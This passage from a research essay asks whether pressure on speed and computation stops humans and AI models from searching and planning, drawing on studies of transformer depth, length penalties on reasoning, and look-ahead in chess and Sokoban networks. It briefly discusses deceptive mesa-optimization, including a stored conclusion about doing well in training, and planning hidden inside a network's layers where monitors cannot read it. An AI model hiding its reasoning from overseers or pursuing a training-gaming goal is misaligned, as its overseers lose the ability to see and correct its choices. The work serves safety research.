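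Suppose a room is bright whenever the lamp is on, and the lamp is on. Someone who accepts any conclusion that repeats the words of the first statement will correctly accept "the room is bright" and reject "the room is dark". But if they are told that the room is bright, and not whether the lamp is on, the same rule will lead them to accept "the lamp is on". That doesn't follow, because the light might come from the window. An experiment that used only the first kind of argument would make this person look logical.

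In *Uncontrolled logic*, Howarth, Handley and Polito tested for logical intuition by asking people to respond to problems at random. They report that the problems' logical structure still influenced the responses, which makes it less likely that the effect depends on people trying to be logical. This doesn't answer the objection about matching, because people could pick up an argument's wording as automatically as its validity.

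The objection also applies to base-rate problems, where a person could succeed by choosing whichever group has the larger number. That rule would fail on another problem De Neys describes, in which one tray has ten marbles, one of them red, and another has 100, nine of them red. The small tray offers the better chance of drawing a red marble, 10% against 9%, but people often prefer the large tray because it has more red ones. A person who answered both kinds of problem quickly and correctly would be more likely to understand proportions.

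The bat-and-two-balls problem is the best reply so far to the objection, because Boissin and colleagues designed it so that the most obvious shortcut would give the wrong answer. But it shows only that some trained people had learned a method for one family of problems, not that untrained people who do well on logic problems are using logic. Even a surface cue can come from earlier reasoning, since someone might have learned in a probability lesson to look for the larger group.

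### Why have two systems?

If intuition can do so much, it isn't obvious why people would also need a slow system, or why they would have exactly two systems. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) treat the number of systems as a problem in resource-rational design. Having more systems lets a mind fit its way of thinking to the situation, but choosing between them takes time and effort. They conclude that the best number depends on how varied the environment is and how hard it is to decide which system to use.

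Suppose 80% of a person's decisions are easy and 20% are hard. A fast system earns 10 points on an easy decision but only 2 on a hard one. A slow system earns 10 on either kind, but uses time worth 3 points.

| What the mind has | Average points per decision |
|---|---|
| Only the fast system | 8.4 |
| Only the slow system | 7 |
| Both | 9.4, minus the cost of choosing between them |

Having both systems is best if choosing between them loses the person less than 1 point. If it loses them 2, they do better with the fast system alone. If every decision is easy, the slow system is not worth having. A third system, for decisions of medium difficulty, might add another 0.2 points, but it would not be worth having if choosing among three systems lost the person 0.5 points more than choosing between two.

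Milli and colleagues find that, under a plausible range of conditions, the best arrangement is a fast system that doesn't deliberate and a slower, more accurate one that does. This implies that limited computation can favour keeping deliberation in reserve, although a result about efficiency can't show that the brain really has two systems. Under strong pressure for speed, the slow system would survive only where problems vary and the difficult ones are easy to spot.

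Training reduces the benefit of having the slow system. If a person learns to handle half of the hard decisions intuitively, the fast system alone earns 9.2 points and both together earn 9.7 before subtracting the penalty for choosing, so the slow system adds 0.5 points instead of 1. If a mind stopped meeting new kinds of problems, deliberation could therefore eventually stop being worth keeping, even though earlier deliberation had produced many of that mind's best intuitions.

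### What speed leaves open

A person who types the right answer to a new bat-and-ball problem within eight seconds does little or no searching for a method. The search happened earlier, and in the training experiments the researchers did most of it. Similarly, the driver who compared routes around the roadworks on Monday can take the new route on Tuesday without thinking and still reach the office. Someone who timed the driver only on Tuesday could not tell that the driver had chosen the route by planning. Fast behaviour is therefore poor evidence that no goal-directed reasoning shaped it.

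This matters for the hope that speed pressure will make trained systems safer. Penalizing the computation a system does each time it is used could stop it from deliberating when it acts, but fast responses left over from earlier deliberation could still serve the wrong goal, as in Carlsmith's example of a stored conclusion about doing well in training. Those responses would probably adapt less well than live planning. Trained participants could often extend their method to two balls, but it didn't help them with the carpenters.

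A fast, successful response also doesn't show that the behaviour ever involved deliberation, since a surface cue may produce the same behaviour. Timing can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test changes the problem so that a stored answer, a shortcut and real understanding each lead to a different response, as the second ball did.

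## Whether biological costs have counterparts in AI training and use

People deliberate less when it delays them or keeps them from something better, and practice lets them skip much of it. A trained network comes under similar pressure only if something in its training or use penalizes deliberation. Some of the pressures on the brain have close counterparts in AI, while others have hardly any. How close the counterpart is depends largely on where in the system the search takes place.

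Most AI systems that work with language are *transformers*, networks that read and write text in *tokens* (words or parts of words). The network writes each token by sending numbers through a fixed series of layers, called a *forward pass*. It then adds the token to the text and runs another pass to write the next one. Developers train many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could search within a single pass, by comparing options in its layers, or across many passes, by comparing them in writing.

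| Cost to a brain | Closest counterpart in AI | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to build and keep tissue | Training budget and the memory that holds the parameters | Anything that needs many parameters, whether rules or search |
| Extra energy for hard thinking | Operations per response | Nothing inside a pass, but all written reasoning in proportion to its length |
| Slow neurons | Number of layers in a pass | Long chains of steps, including deep lookahead, but not wide comparisons |
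| Competition for shared capacity | Units and layers that several functions need | Whatever improves the output least for the space it takes |
| Elapsed time | Waiting time, and training penalties on long reasoning | All long reasoning, whether or not it is search |

Of these five pressures, only the limited number of layers restricts search more than it restricts most other computation, and it mainly affects search that looks many steps ahead.

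### Search inside a forward pass

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a recent model with 40 layers and 552 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses only 16 billion of them for each token it writes. Each of those 16 billion takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so writing a token takes about 32 billion operations.

The network performs these operations whatever algorithm its parameters implement. Suppose one version picks a chess move from stored rules, while another compares three moves and picks the best. Both multiply and add the same number of times, and a layer that contributes nothing to the choice takes as many operations as a layer that determines it. Replacing the search with rules would therefore save no computation. Standard training wouldn't reward a saving either, because its score depends only on the output. If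 comparing three moves makes the output slightly better, training would tend to strengthen the comparison, with no penalty for the computation it uses.

The number of operations per token rises by about a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, and the model uses half as many parameters per token to read a prompt as to write a response. These differences depend on the text, not on whether the network searches.

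The argument that training will replace search with heuristics that do equally well depends on a penalty on computation. There is no such penalty within a standard forward pass, which weakens the argument. As in Hubinger's example of a network with 100 layers, a network gains nothing by finishing early. A learned search only has to fit into the available layers and units and make better use of them than an alternative would.

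That second condition is an opportunity cost. Suppose a search needs 12 of the 40 layers and would reduce the network's errors by 3 points. Training should favour the search if the best other use of those layers would reduce errors by 2 points, but not if it would reduce them by 5. The same would be true of a set of grammar rules that took up 12 layers and reduced errors by 3 points, so this pressure isn't specific to search.

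Competition for capacity within a network resembles the competition for shared capacity that may make mental effort unpleasant, but training settles most of it before anyone uses the system. A person, by contrast, can decide from one minute to the next whether to plan a holiday or do the accounts. The same units in a network may still do different work on different inputs, but once training has given capacity to a search, there is little benefit in leaving the search idle.

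Hubinger and colleagues think that limiting a network's size, like penalising its description length, could even favour search, because a general search procedure is compact. However, they also expect larger networks to be more likely to search, because a larger network can represent more algorithms. A network's size alone is therefore weak evidence about whether it searches.

The balance between storage and computation may matter more. DeepSeek's model uses less than 3% of its main parameters for each token it writes. It has another 196 billion parameters in a memory module and looks up only a few of them at a time. A model built this way can store a huge number of responses without performing more operations. This is similar to Hubinger's description of the brain as having plenty of local memory but slow serial steps, and it may be the closest that current designs come to a pressure towards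 heuristics. But it makes heuristics easier to store without making search within a forward pass any harder.

### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Hard thought adds only about 5% to the brain's energy use, and search inside a forward pass adds no operations. In both cases, having and running the system takes nearly all the resources, and using it to plan takes little or nothing more. To that extent, brains are a reasonable guide to what happens inside a pass.

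The comparison fails when a model reasons in writing. A brain keeps running while a person daydreams, but a network performs no operations until someone gives it a task. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long. A model that writes it directly runs about 100 passes. If it first writes 4,900 tokens of reasoning, it runs 5,000 passes and performs about 50 times as many operations. A person who thinks for 50 minutes instead of one also uses more energy, but the brain would have used nearly all of it in that time anyway. Compared with doing nothing, written reasoning therefore increases a model's energy use far more than thinking increases a person's.

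It also takes up memory. DeepSeek's model keeps at least 890 bytes in fast memory for every token of the text so far, or nearly a gigabyte for a million tokens. The company designed the model largely to reduce this figure, which is about a quarter of its predecessor's.

Each animal has to grow and feed its own brain, whereas a company can train a network once and then run as many copies as its hardware allows. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers used far more computation to train many models than to run them. They thought it was therefore generally better to do most of the optimization during training and leave the network with finely tuned heuristics.

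Long written reasoning makes that premise less certain. DeepSeek trained its model on 45 trillion tokens before refining it with rewards. Learning from a token takes roughly three times as many operations as writing one, so the model would use as much computation as this first stage of training after writing about 135 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per response, that is 13.5 billion responses. A popular model could plausibly reach this, and its developers would then save more computation by shortening responses than by shortening training.

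Copying also changes the tradeoff between different uses of time. A person who spends an hour planning can't spend the same hour on anything else. A company can run a second copy of a network for the other task, or have ten copies explore ten plans at once, which takes ten times as many operations but hardly any more time. The tradeoff returns when hardware is scarce, because long reasoning for one user leaves less computation for the others. But the company faces that tradeoff, and it affects the network only if developers build it into the training or limit how long the model can reason.

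### Neurons, layers and tokens

The slowness of neurons has the clearest counterpart in AI. If a neuron takes 5 to 10 milliseconds to receive signals and pass one on, a chain of neurons can complete 50 to 100 steps in half a second, which is slightly less time than people needed to override a well-practised response in the experiments on habit. Seeing the problem and moving a finger take up some of these steps, leaving fewer for choosing a response.

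DeepSeek's model has 40 layers, and its larger relative DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61, according to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. If each layer counts as one step, neurons would need 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to perform 40 steps in sequence and 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to perform 61. A single pass through either model is therefore closer in serial depth to a quick human reaction than to a minute of careful thought.

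Written reasoning changes this because each token adds another pass through the model. A reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens, close to the model's average on a mathematics competition at a low effort setting, involves 200,000 layers run in sequence. At 100 to 200 steps a second, a chain of neurons would need 17 to 33 minutes for the same number of steps.

These figures are only a rough guide, because a layer is not a single step. Sheffield and colleagues count the simplest possible operations, each of which combines two numbers. They estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

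depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where d is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. If d is 4,096 and the text is 32,768 tokens long, each layer has a depth of 48 + 15 + 17 = 80, and 40 layers have a depth of 3,200. Most of this comes from adding up long lists of numbers in pairs, like the office clerks. A neuron also combines many signals in what we have counted as one step, so comparing neurons with layers is fairer than comparing them with these smaller operations.

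The count also depends on which operations are allowed. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a maximum depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) had put it at 4,490 using more restricted operations. Not every step helps a network plan, either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 steps of depth from repeating a small calculation that keeps its numbers in proportion. This calculation works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can hardly contain a search.

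A more important difference is that brains contain loops. Signals can return to the same neurons repeatedly, so a person can follow a silent chain of thought for much longer than half a second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in a standard transformer, the later layers' results can reach the earlier layers of the next pass only through the token the model writes. Gemma 3 chooses from 262,144 possible tokens, so each one carries at most 18 bits. A transformer that searches over many passes therefore has to write out its intermediate results in small pieces.

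### Which searches a shallow network can do

Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network with a limited number of layers would have difficulty doing much planning in a single pass. They base this on a 1987 result about planning when actions have uncertain effects and each one changes the choices available later. If some widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve such problems in general.

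Other searches need little depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) considers, among other problems, whether any route connects two points in a network. On standard assumptions, transformers with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem for inputs of every length. Transformers can solve it if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so that each doubling of the input requires only a few more layers. On a road map, for example, one round of computation can find which places are within two roads of each other. Combining those results gives the places within four roads, then eight, and after ten rounds every pair within 1,024. This takes many operations, but most can happen at the same time.

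These results concern problems that grow without limit, so they don't establish how much a 40-layer network could search when it has only a few options to compare, as the driver did at the closed road. If limited depth discourages search, it should discourage looking many steps ahead far more than comparing many short routes.

Developers have mostly left in place the limit that a model's depth sets on serial steps per token, and have instead added steps by having models write more reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of models with published parameters has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. They expect depth to double every three to four years if recent trends continue.

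They could also send the numbers through the same layers several times before each token. A 40-layer network that runs its layers three times has the depth of 120 layers but the parameters of 40. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used this method in part of its Astra model to save computing power. Kahn also reports that OpenAI's researchers say they limited it to keep the model's reasoning readable. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

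Some designs vary the number of repeats from one input to the next. In these designs, a search that needed more repeats would take more operations, so the argument that search within a pass requires no extra computation would not hold. Developers could then penalise repeats during training, which would be much closer to the speed pressure that safety researchers have in mind.

### Who sets the price

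Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal's number of surviving offspring reflects its energy use, reaction time, injuries and everything else about it, so a planning circuit isn't selected separately. Planning can spread if it wastes some food but prevents a few deaths. Standard training has no such combined measure, which gives Pope's objection to evolutionary analogies some force here. We can't assume that training penalizes a network for slow or wasteful computation just because natural selection penalized animals for it.

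Learning within a lifetime penalizes delay and missed alternatives. This penalty falls on deliberation in particular, as in Keramati and colleagues' model, because deliberation takes longer than habit. But the animal can already plan, and the penalty mainly affects how often it does so. The closest counterpart in AI is training that gives an existing model more reward for shorter reasoning, not the earlier training that first produces its abilities.

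Gradient descent doesn't penalize a network for the operations it performs in a forward pass. But it could still work against search, because it reaches new algorithms through a series of small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. For example, a network that can predict the results of its moves but can't yet compare them may gain nothing from its predictions, and training would then do little to develop the rest of the procedure.

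This obstacle affects search more than simple rules, but it would remain even if computation were instant and unlimited. Natural selection also works mostly through small changes, yet it produced animals that plan. Their ancestors may have used the components of planning for other purposes, such as predicting where prey would go next. Networks could likewise develop these components by learning to predict text about people making plans.

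Developers can put a price on reasoning directly. When DeepSeek trained its model with rewards, it subtracted points for long reasoning:

deduction = min{C, k × ℓ / L}, where k = k₀ × e^(−(b − b₀)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, C is the largest possible deduction and k controls the penalty for using more tokens. An instruction gives the model an effort level, b, between 1 and 100. At b₀, the lowest effort level used in training, k equals k₀. It falls as b rises, at a rate that depends on τ.

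Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, L is 10,000 and k is 0.1. Another 1,000 tokens of reasoning then reduce the model's score by 0.01 points, so they are worthwhile if they raise its chance of being correct by more than 1 percentage point. At a higher effort level, where k might be 0.02, they are worthwhile if they raise it by more than 0.2 percentage points. If C is 0.3, the deduction at the lower effort level stops growing after 30,000 tokens.

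DeepSeek-AI's general rule is that the preferred response length is the point where one more token improves the chance of success by as much as it reduces the reward. Resource-rational theories apply the same rule to human thought, but here a developer sets the penalty for each token. DeepSeek also compares each response only with others to the same problem at the same effort level, so a single network can learn to reason briefly when the penalty is high and longer when it is low, much as a person thinks less when busy without losing the ability to think more.

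The penalty depends only on length, so a thousand tokens of arithmetic lose as many points as a thousand tokens spent comparing plans. It discourages search in particular only if search takes more tokens than other ways of reaching an equally good answer. Search often does take more, because the model has to describe options that it then rejects. But a model that plans well could also save tokens by avoiding a long series of failed attempts.

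Training can also favour short reasoning without anyone intending it. DeepSeek's system generates many responses at once and starts learning when enough of them are ready. Short responses finish first and would otherwise dominate the early batches, so the company discards some of them. Finishing sooner gives a response more influence on training, which is a direct form of speed pressure.

Penalizing written reasoning might also move search into the model's layers instead of removing it. Sheffield and colleagues mention work that trains a model to carry out several steps of its written reasoning inside a single pass, without adding any layers. A strong penalty on length could push a model in the same direction. A long plan with many dependent steps wouldn't fit into 40 layers, but a comparison of a few options might. That comparison would then go unpenalized, and it would be much harder to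 see than one written out in text that people can read.

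## How trained systems deliberate when computation is cheap or priced

Trained systems already carry out long tasks with many dependent steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models now succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, most of them in software, up from about an hour in March 2025.

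A system that finishes a 27-hour task must keep working towards a result and change its approach when something fails. This is goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the system represents an objective internally, as a mesa-optimizer would. The goal may come from the user's instructions, and the plan may exist only in the text the model writes as it works. Researchers have to analyse that text, change it, or look inside the network to find out how these systems choose.

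### Deep search with little effect on the move

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play each other at four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues used to study people. They could read the full written reasoning of 14 of the models, which gave them 9,696 traces. They used another model, GPT-5, to turn each trace into a tree of the moves and replies considered in it.

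The trees were shallow, with the longest line in a trace averaging 1.78 moves, counting each player's turn as a move. No model averaged more than 3.48. People are estimated to look four to six moves ahead, but the comparison is rough because the researchers read the language models' trees from text, while the human figure comes from a model fitted to people's moves. Language models that considered more positions won more games, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, searched more and won more when the researchers raised its effort setting. But among language models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked further ahead did no better.

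Chen and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting which move a model would choose. A *myopic* formula scores the position immediately after each move considered in the trace. A full-tree formula starts from the end of each line and works backwards, assuming both players choose their best replies. The myopic formula predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data. When only one formula was right, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that look-ahead improved predictions of people's moves.

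To test what caused the choices, the researchers deleted parts of the reasoning in three models and had each model choose again.

| Text removed | How often the move changed in each model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
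| The final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The written reasoning therefore mattered, but mainly the part about each move's immediate consequences. Restoring deeper analysis lowered the last row only to 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4%. The experiment may understate the role of deep search, because a short paragraph about a move can include a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead. Still, the formulas support the same conclusion without relying on deletion.

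This way of choosing moves resembles the one-step search that Collins and colleagues describe in people new to a game. Unusually, the models also wrote out longer sequences of moves but made little use of them.

Chen and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A transformer may have trouble carrying the value of a distant position back through a long text. The models may have learned other rules, such as responding to obvious threats. Their predictions of distant positions may also be so unreliable that ignoring them is sensible. Finally, they suggest that people's deliberation still affects their decisions because it takes effort, while nothing in these models' training removes deliberation that has no effect. If this is right, a penalty on reasoning should first remove the text that doesn't affect the decision, and the remaining text should influence it more.

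The title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggests a rival explanation. Training often rewards only a correct final answer, whether or not the written reasoning produced it. In that case, penalizing computation might shorten the reasoning without making the answer depend on it more.

### Long failures and short ones

People and models also respond differently to hard problems. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from thousands of human attempts and from six models that write out their reasoning, on three kinds of problem. H-ARC puzzles require finding a visual rule and using it to fill in a grid. INTUIT questions cover everyday physical and social situations, and Cortes problems test reasoning about relations.

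The models tended to reason longer on H-ARC puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the size of the reasoning budget made no difference to how well the effort of two GPT-OSS models matched people's, so giving models more room to reason may not bring them closer to people in this respect.

On H-ARC, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' successful attempts were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. The pattern on INTUIT was similar, though the difference for people was not statistically significant. On Cortes, when Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both. Analysing them together showed a difference between people and models like the one on H-ARC, but each model had made only five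 to eight errors.

"Humans disengage" describes only some of the people who failed. In the quickest quarter of failed H-ARC attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, which suggests that some of them stopped early, but in the slowest quarter they typically made 79. Models used more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" when they failed on H-ARC, and repeated themselves more when they failed on Cortes, even compared with successful reasoning of the same length.

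A model that isn't penalized for long reasoning could reason at length and still fail, simply because even a tiny chance of improvement makes more tokens worthwhile. Wang discusses an explanation of this kind, but adds that people's and models' estimates of how likely further work is to help may also differ.

The data can't separate these explanations. The models failed most of the H-ARC puzzles (DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of its 298 scored answers wrong), and each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is partly between different models. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write separate reasoning before it answers, also produced longer answers when it was wrong on Cortes, so training in reasoning may have little to do with why wrong answers are longer. Wang proposes giving models randomly chosen token budgets on repeated attempts, which would show whether the extra reasoning improves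 their chances of answering correctly.

### Matching effort to the problem

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that models can save computation without any reward for doing so. Their task is like working out which two of several switches control a lamp, given the rule that connects them and a record of earlier trials. A model can check each pair of switches against the trials, or it can go through the trials and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit. The second method requires tracking many pairs at once, but it saves work if each trial rules out a lot of them.

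The study used 3,000 problems and four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. With three or four variables, the models mostly checked pairs one at a time. They used elimination more often as the number of variables rose to 16, which gives 120 pairs. A trial usually rules out fewer pairs when the rule is that the lamp lights if exactly one of the two switches is on, or the reverse. Under these rules, the DeepSeek models used elimination less, and the Qwen models hardly used it.

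The change of method is better evidence of adaptation than the longer reasoning on larger problems, because even a model that always used the same method would write more when it had more pairs to check. The size of the problem and the number of trials explained only a modest part of the variation in method. Another language model classified the methods, and it agreed with human labels in 86% of the test cases. The study had no human participants. The models may have learned these methods from text written by people, who had their own reasons to save effort.

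Choosing a suitable method for one problem is also easier than dividing effort among several. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question had a point value, and all the questions on an exam shared one token budget.

The models mostly worked through the questions in order. In the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's place in the exam and the amount of reasoning it received was −0.48, so later questions got less. The correlation between point value and reasoning was only 0.11. The five models that the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. When the researchers told the models to plan how to use the budget, the models spread their reasoning more evenly but still didn't favour questions worth more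 points.

Stating a budget in the instructions therefore isn't enough to make a model ration its reasoning well. People learn from experience what happens when they spend too long on the first exam question. A model's training might never have included anything similar, so the more relevant test is to penalize longer reasoning during training.

### Training with a price on length

The mildest way to discourage long reasoning is to train a model mainly on its own shorter correct answers. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) had an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer each training problem four times, then trained it mainly on the two shortest correct answers to each problem. After two rounds of this, the model used about a third fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before.

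Lorup also investigated which part of the reasoning the new training had removed. The experiment interrupted a copy of the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and made the model answer at once, to find the point after which the answer no longer changed. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the original model's reasoning came after that point, compared with 41% after the new training. Across these problems and a second, broader set, 86% of the tokens saved came from this later part.

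This fits the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that when models have little reason to limit their deliberation, it includes text that doesn't affect the decision, and that some pressure would remove this text. But it is clear only in hindsight that the text had no effect, because later reasoning may check an answer that could have been wrong. When Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three answers in a row agreed, its accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points. The shorter reasoning also hurt performance on long problems. When both models could use up to 80,000 tokens, the new one solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems, with most of the shortfall in competition mathematics.

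A higher price can remove reasoning that the model needs. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens

After 50 training steps, the average answer to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The training was meant to raise the average reward, which was accuracy minus a penalty of 0.005 per token. On these figures, the reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the penalty fell by more than accuracy did. The developers would have to lower the penalty per token to get the accuracy back.

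Rewarding short answers doesn't always keep them short, either. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), this kind of training at first shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning without lowering the model's accuracy. Later, the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers became longer. Wang also found that models wrote the most when their answers were wrong.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether pressure to keep reasoning short ties it to decisions. They trained three models with three kinds of pressure: a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. They then asked other models to predict how each trained model would answer a question similar to one it had already answered, with and without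 reading its reasoning on the first question. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the reasoning provides. For example, if the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it provides 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%.

These scores fell significantly in 11 of the 15 comparisons, although they should have risen if training for shorter reasoning made written reasoning a better guide to decisions. For Olmo3-7B, training with a target length cut the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the score from 38.4% to around 21%. In one encouraging exception, Qwen3-8B learned to reason more briefly than in its other attempts, and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1% as its reasoning became 65% shorter.

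Most of the decline came from the trained models answering less consistently. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can predict all its answers. Changes in the scores correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). The models still usually mentioned when a user's opinion or a misleading hint had influenced them, except after very heavy shortening.

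These results count against the idea that any penalty on computation will make reasoning determine a model's decisions, but they don't refute the narrower suggestion about four-in-a-row. They concern whether someone can predict a model's answer to a similar question, which is different from whether deleting a paragraph would have changed its answer to the original one. The models were also trained to be brief on mathematics and then tested on other tasks. A direct test would train models to play four-in-a-row with a penalty for each token, then repeat the deletions. If the problem is that deliberation is penalized too little, the deep analysis that remains should affect more of their moves.

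None of these studies found that search disappeared, but they measured the total length of the reasoning, not how many options a model compared. A moderate penalty on computation shortened the reasoning with little loss in performance, while a high one made the model worse at its task. Some of the search may also have moved into the models' layers.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Networks can look ahead without writing anything. The best-known example is the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines the network with a separate search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched this procedure off and studied how the network chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. A pass takes the same amount of computation whether or not the network looks ahead.

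They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't. In each, the right move depends on what the player will do after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of that later move in three ways:

- They replaced the network's internal record of one square with its record from a slightly different position. Doing this to the square where the later move would end could lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%, on average. Nearly all other squares mattered much less.
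- They blocked one connection that carried information from that square to the square where the first move would end. It was one of about 1.5 million such connections, yet in more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking it would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less.
- They trained a *probe*, a simple program that tries to read information from a network's internal activity. It identified the later move correctly 92% of the time. A similar probe managed only 15% on a network with random settings when it had to find just the square where the move would end.

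A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so the first two results are better evidence that the later move influences the choice. But Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead. The network had learned from games in which another version of Leela did search, so it had the results of search to imitate.

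In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that in puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found faint traces of future moves as far as the seventh, counting each player's turn. How much a future move mattered depended heavily on the type of position, so the network probably doesn't apply one general search procedure everywhere.

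Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that the network will play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified the move the network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. The same tests as before showed that look-ahead was still working. The final layers favoured safer moves, whereas 87% of these puzzles involved giving up a piece. Weakening this preference for safety let the network solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

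This is a little like a habit overriding a plan, although here both come from the same training and operate in the same pass. It also complicates the explanation based on penalties for computation. The language models' deep analysis may fail to affect their moves because writing it carries no penalty, but a chess network can fail to act on the result of its look-ahead because of a learned preference that usually leads to good moves.

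### A network that plans in Sokoban

The chess network could learn from another system's searches, but a network that plays Sokoban learned from reward alone. In this puzzle, a player moves around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network has no built-in model of how the boxes move, and it passes information through the same layers three times before each step.

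Their probes could be used to predict, many steps in advance, which way the network would move and which way it would push each box. Together, these predictions formed routes across the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route and built another.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plans and showed that they caused the network's behaviour. They designed levels with a short and a long way to reach the goal, and altered the network's internal activity so that it represented the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the network then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of a similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

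Extra time also improved the network's plans. When the researchers made it wait for five steps, its predictions of its own later moves became more accurate with each round of computation. This benefit from waiting appeared during training as the plans became clearer.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that plans improve with more computation in a network of this design, and reports that the network learned to "pace". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identified parts of such a network that represent movement in particular directions, and explained much of how they extend a plan. It also reports that showing the network the first position ten times before it acts raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7%.

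These networks are good evidence against the claim that limited computation prevents training from producing search. They can't show what would happen if training penalized computation, because their training capped the computation at each step but let them use all of it without penalty. Sokoban and chess also reward planning unusually well. A network trained on a more repetitive task might learn rules that work without planning.

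### Could priced reasoning move inside?

Language models can also do some planning within a pass. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and changes the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first. The study found this kind of planning in Qwen3 models, and larger models did it better. But preparing for a word is a much smaller task than comparing the results of several actions.

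*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested longer chains of steps. Its models learned to plan within a single pass only when training happened to lead them to the complete procedure, because training gave no credit for partly correct plans. They learned to plan further ahead than earlier work had suggested they could, but did much worse than networks trained first on short problems and then on longer ones. Trained this way, even small networks can plan at least 15 steps almost perfectly.

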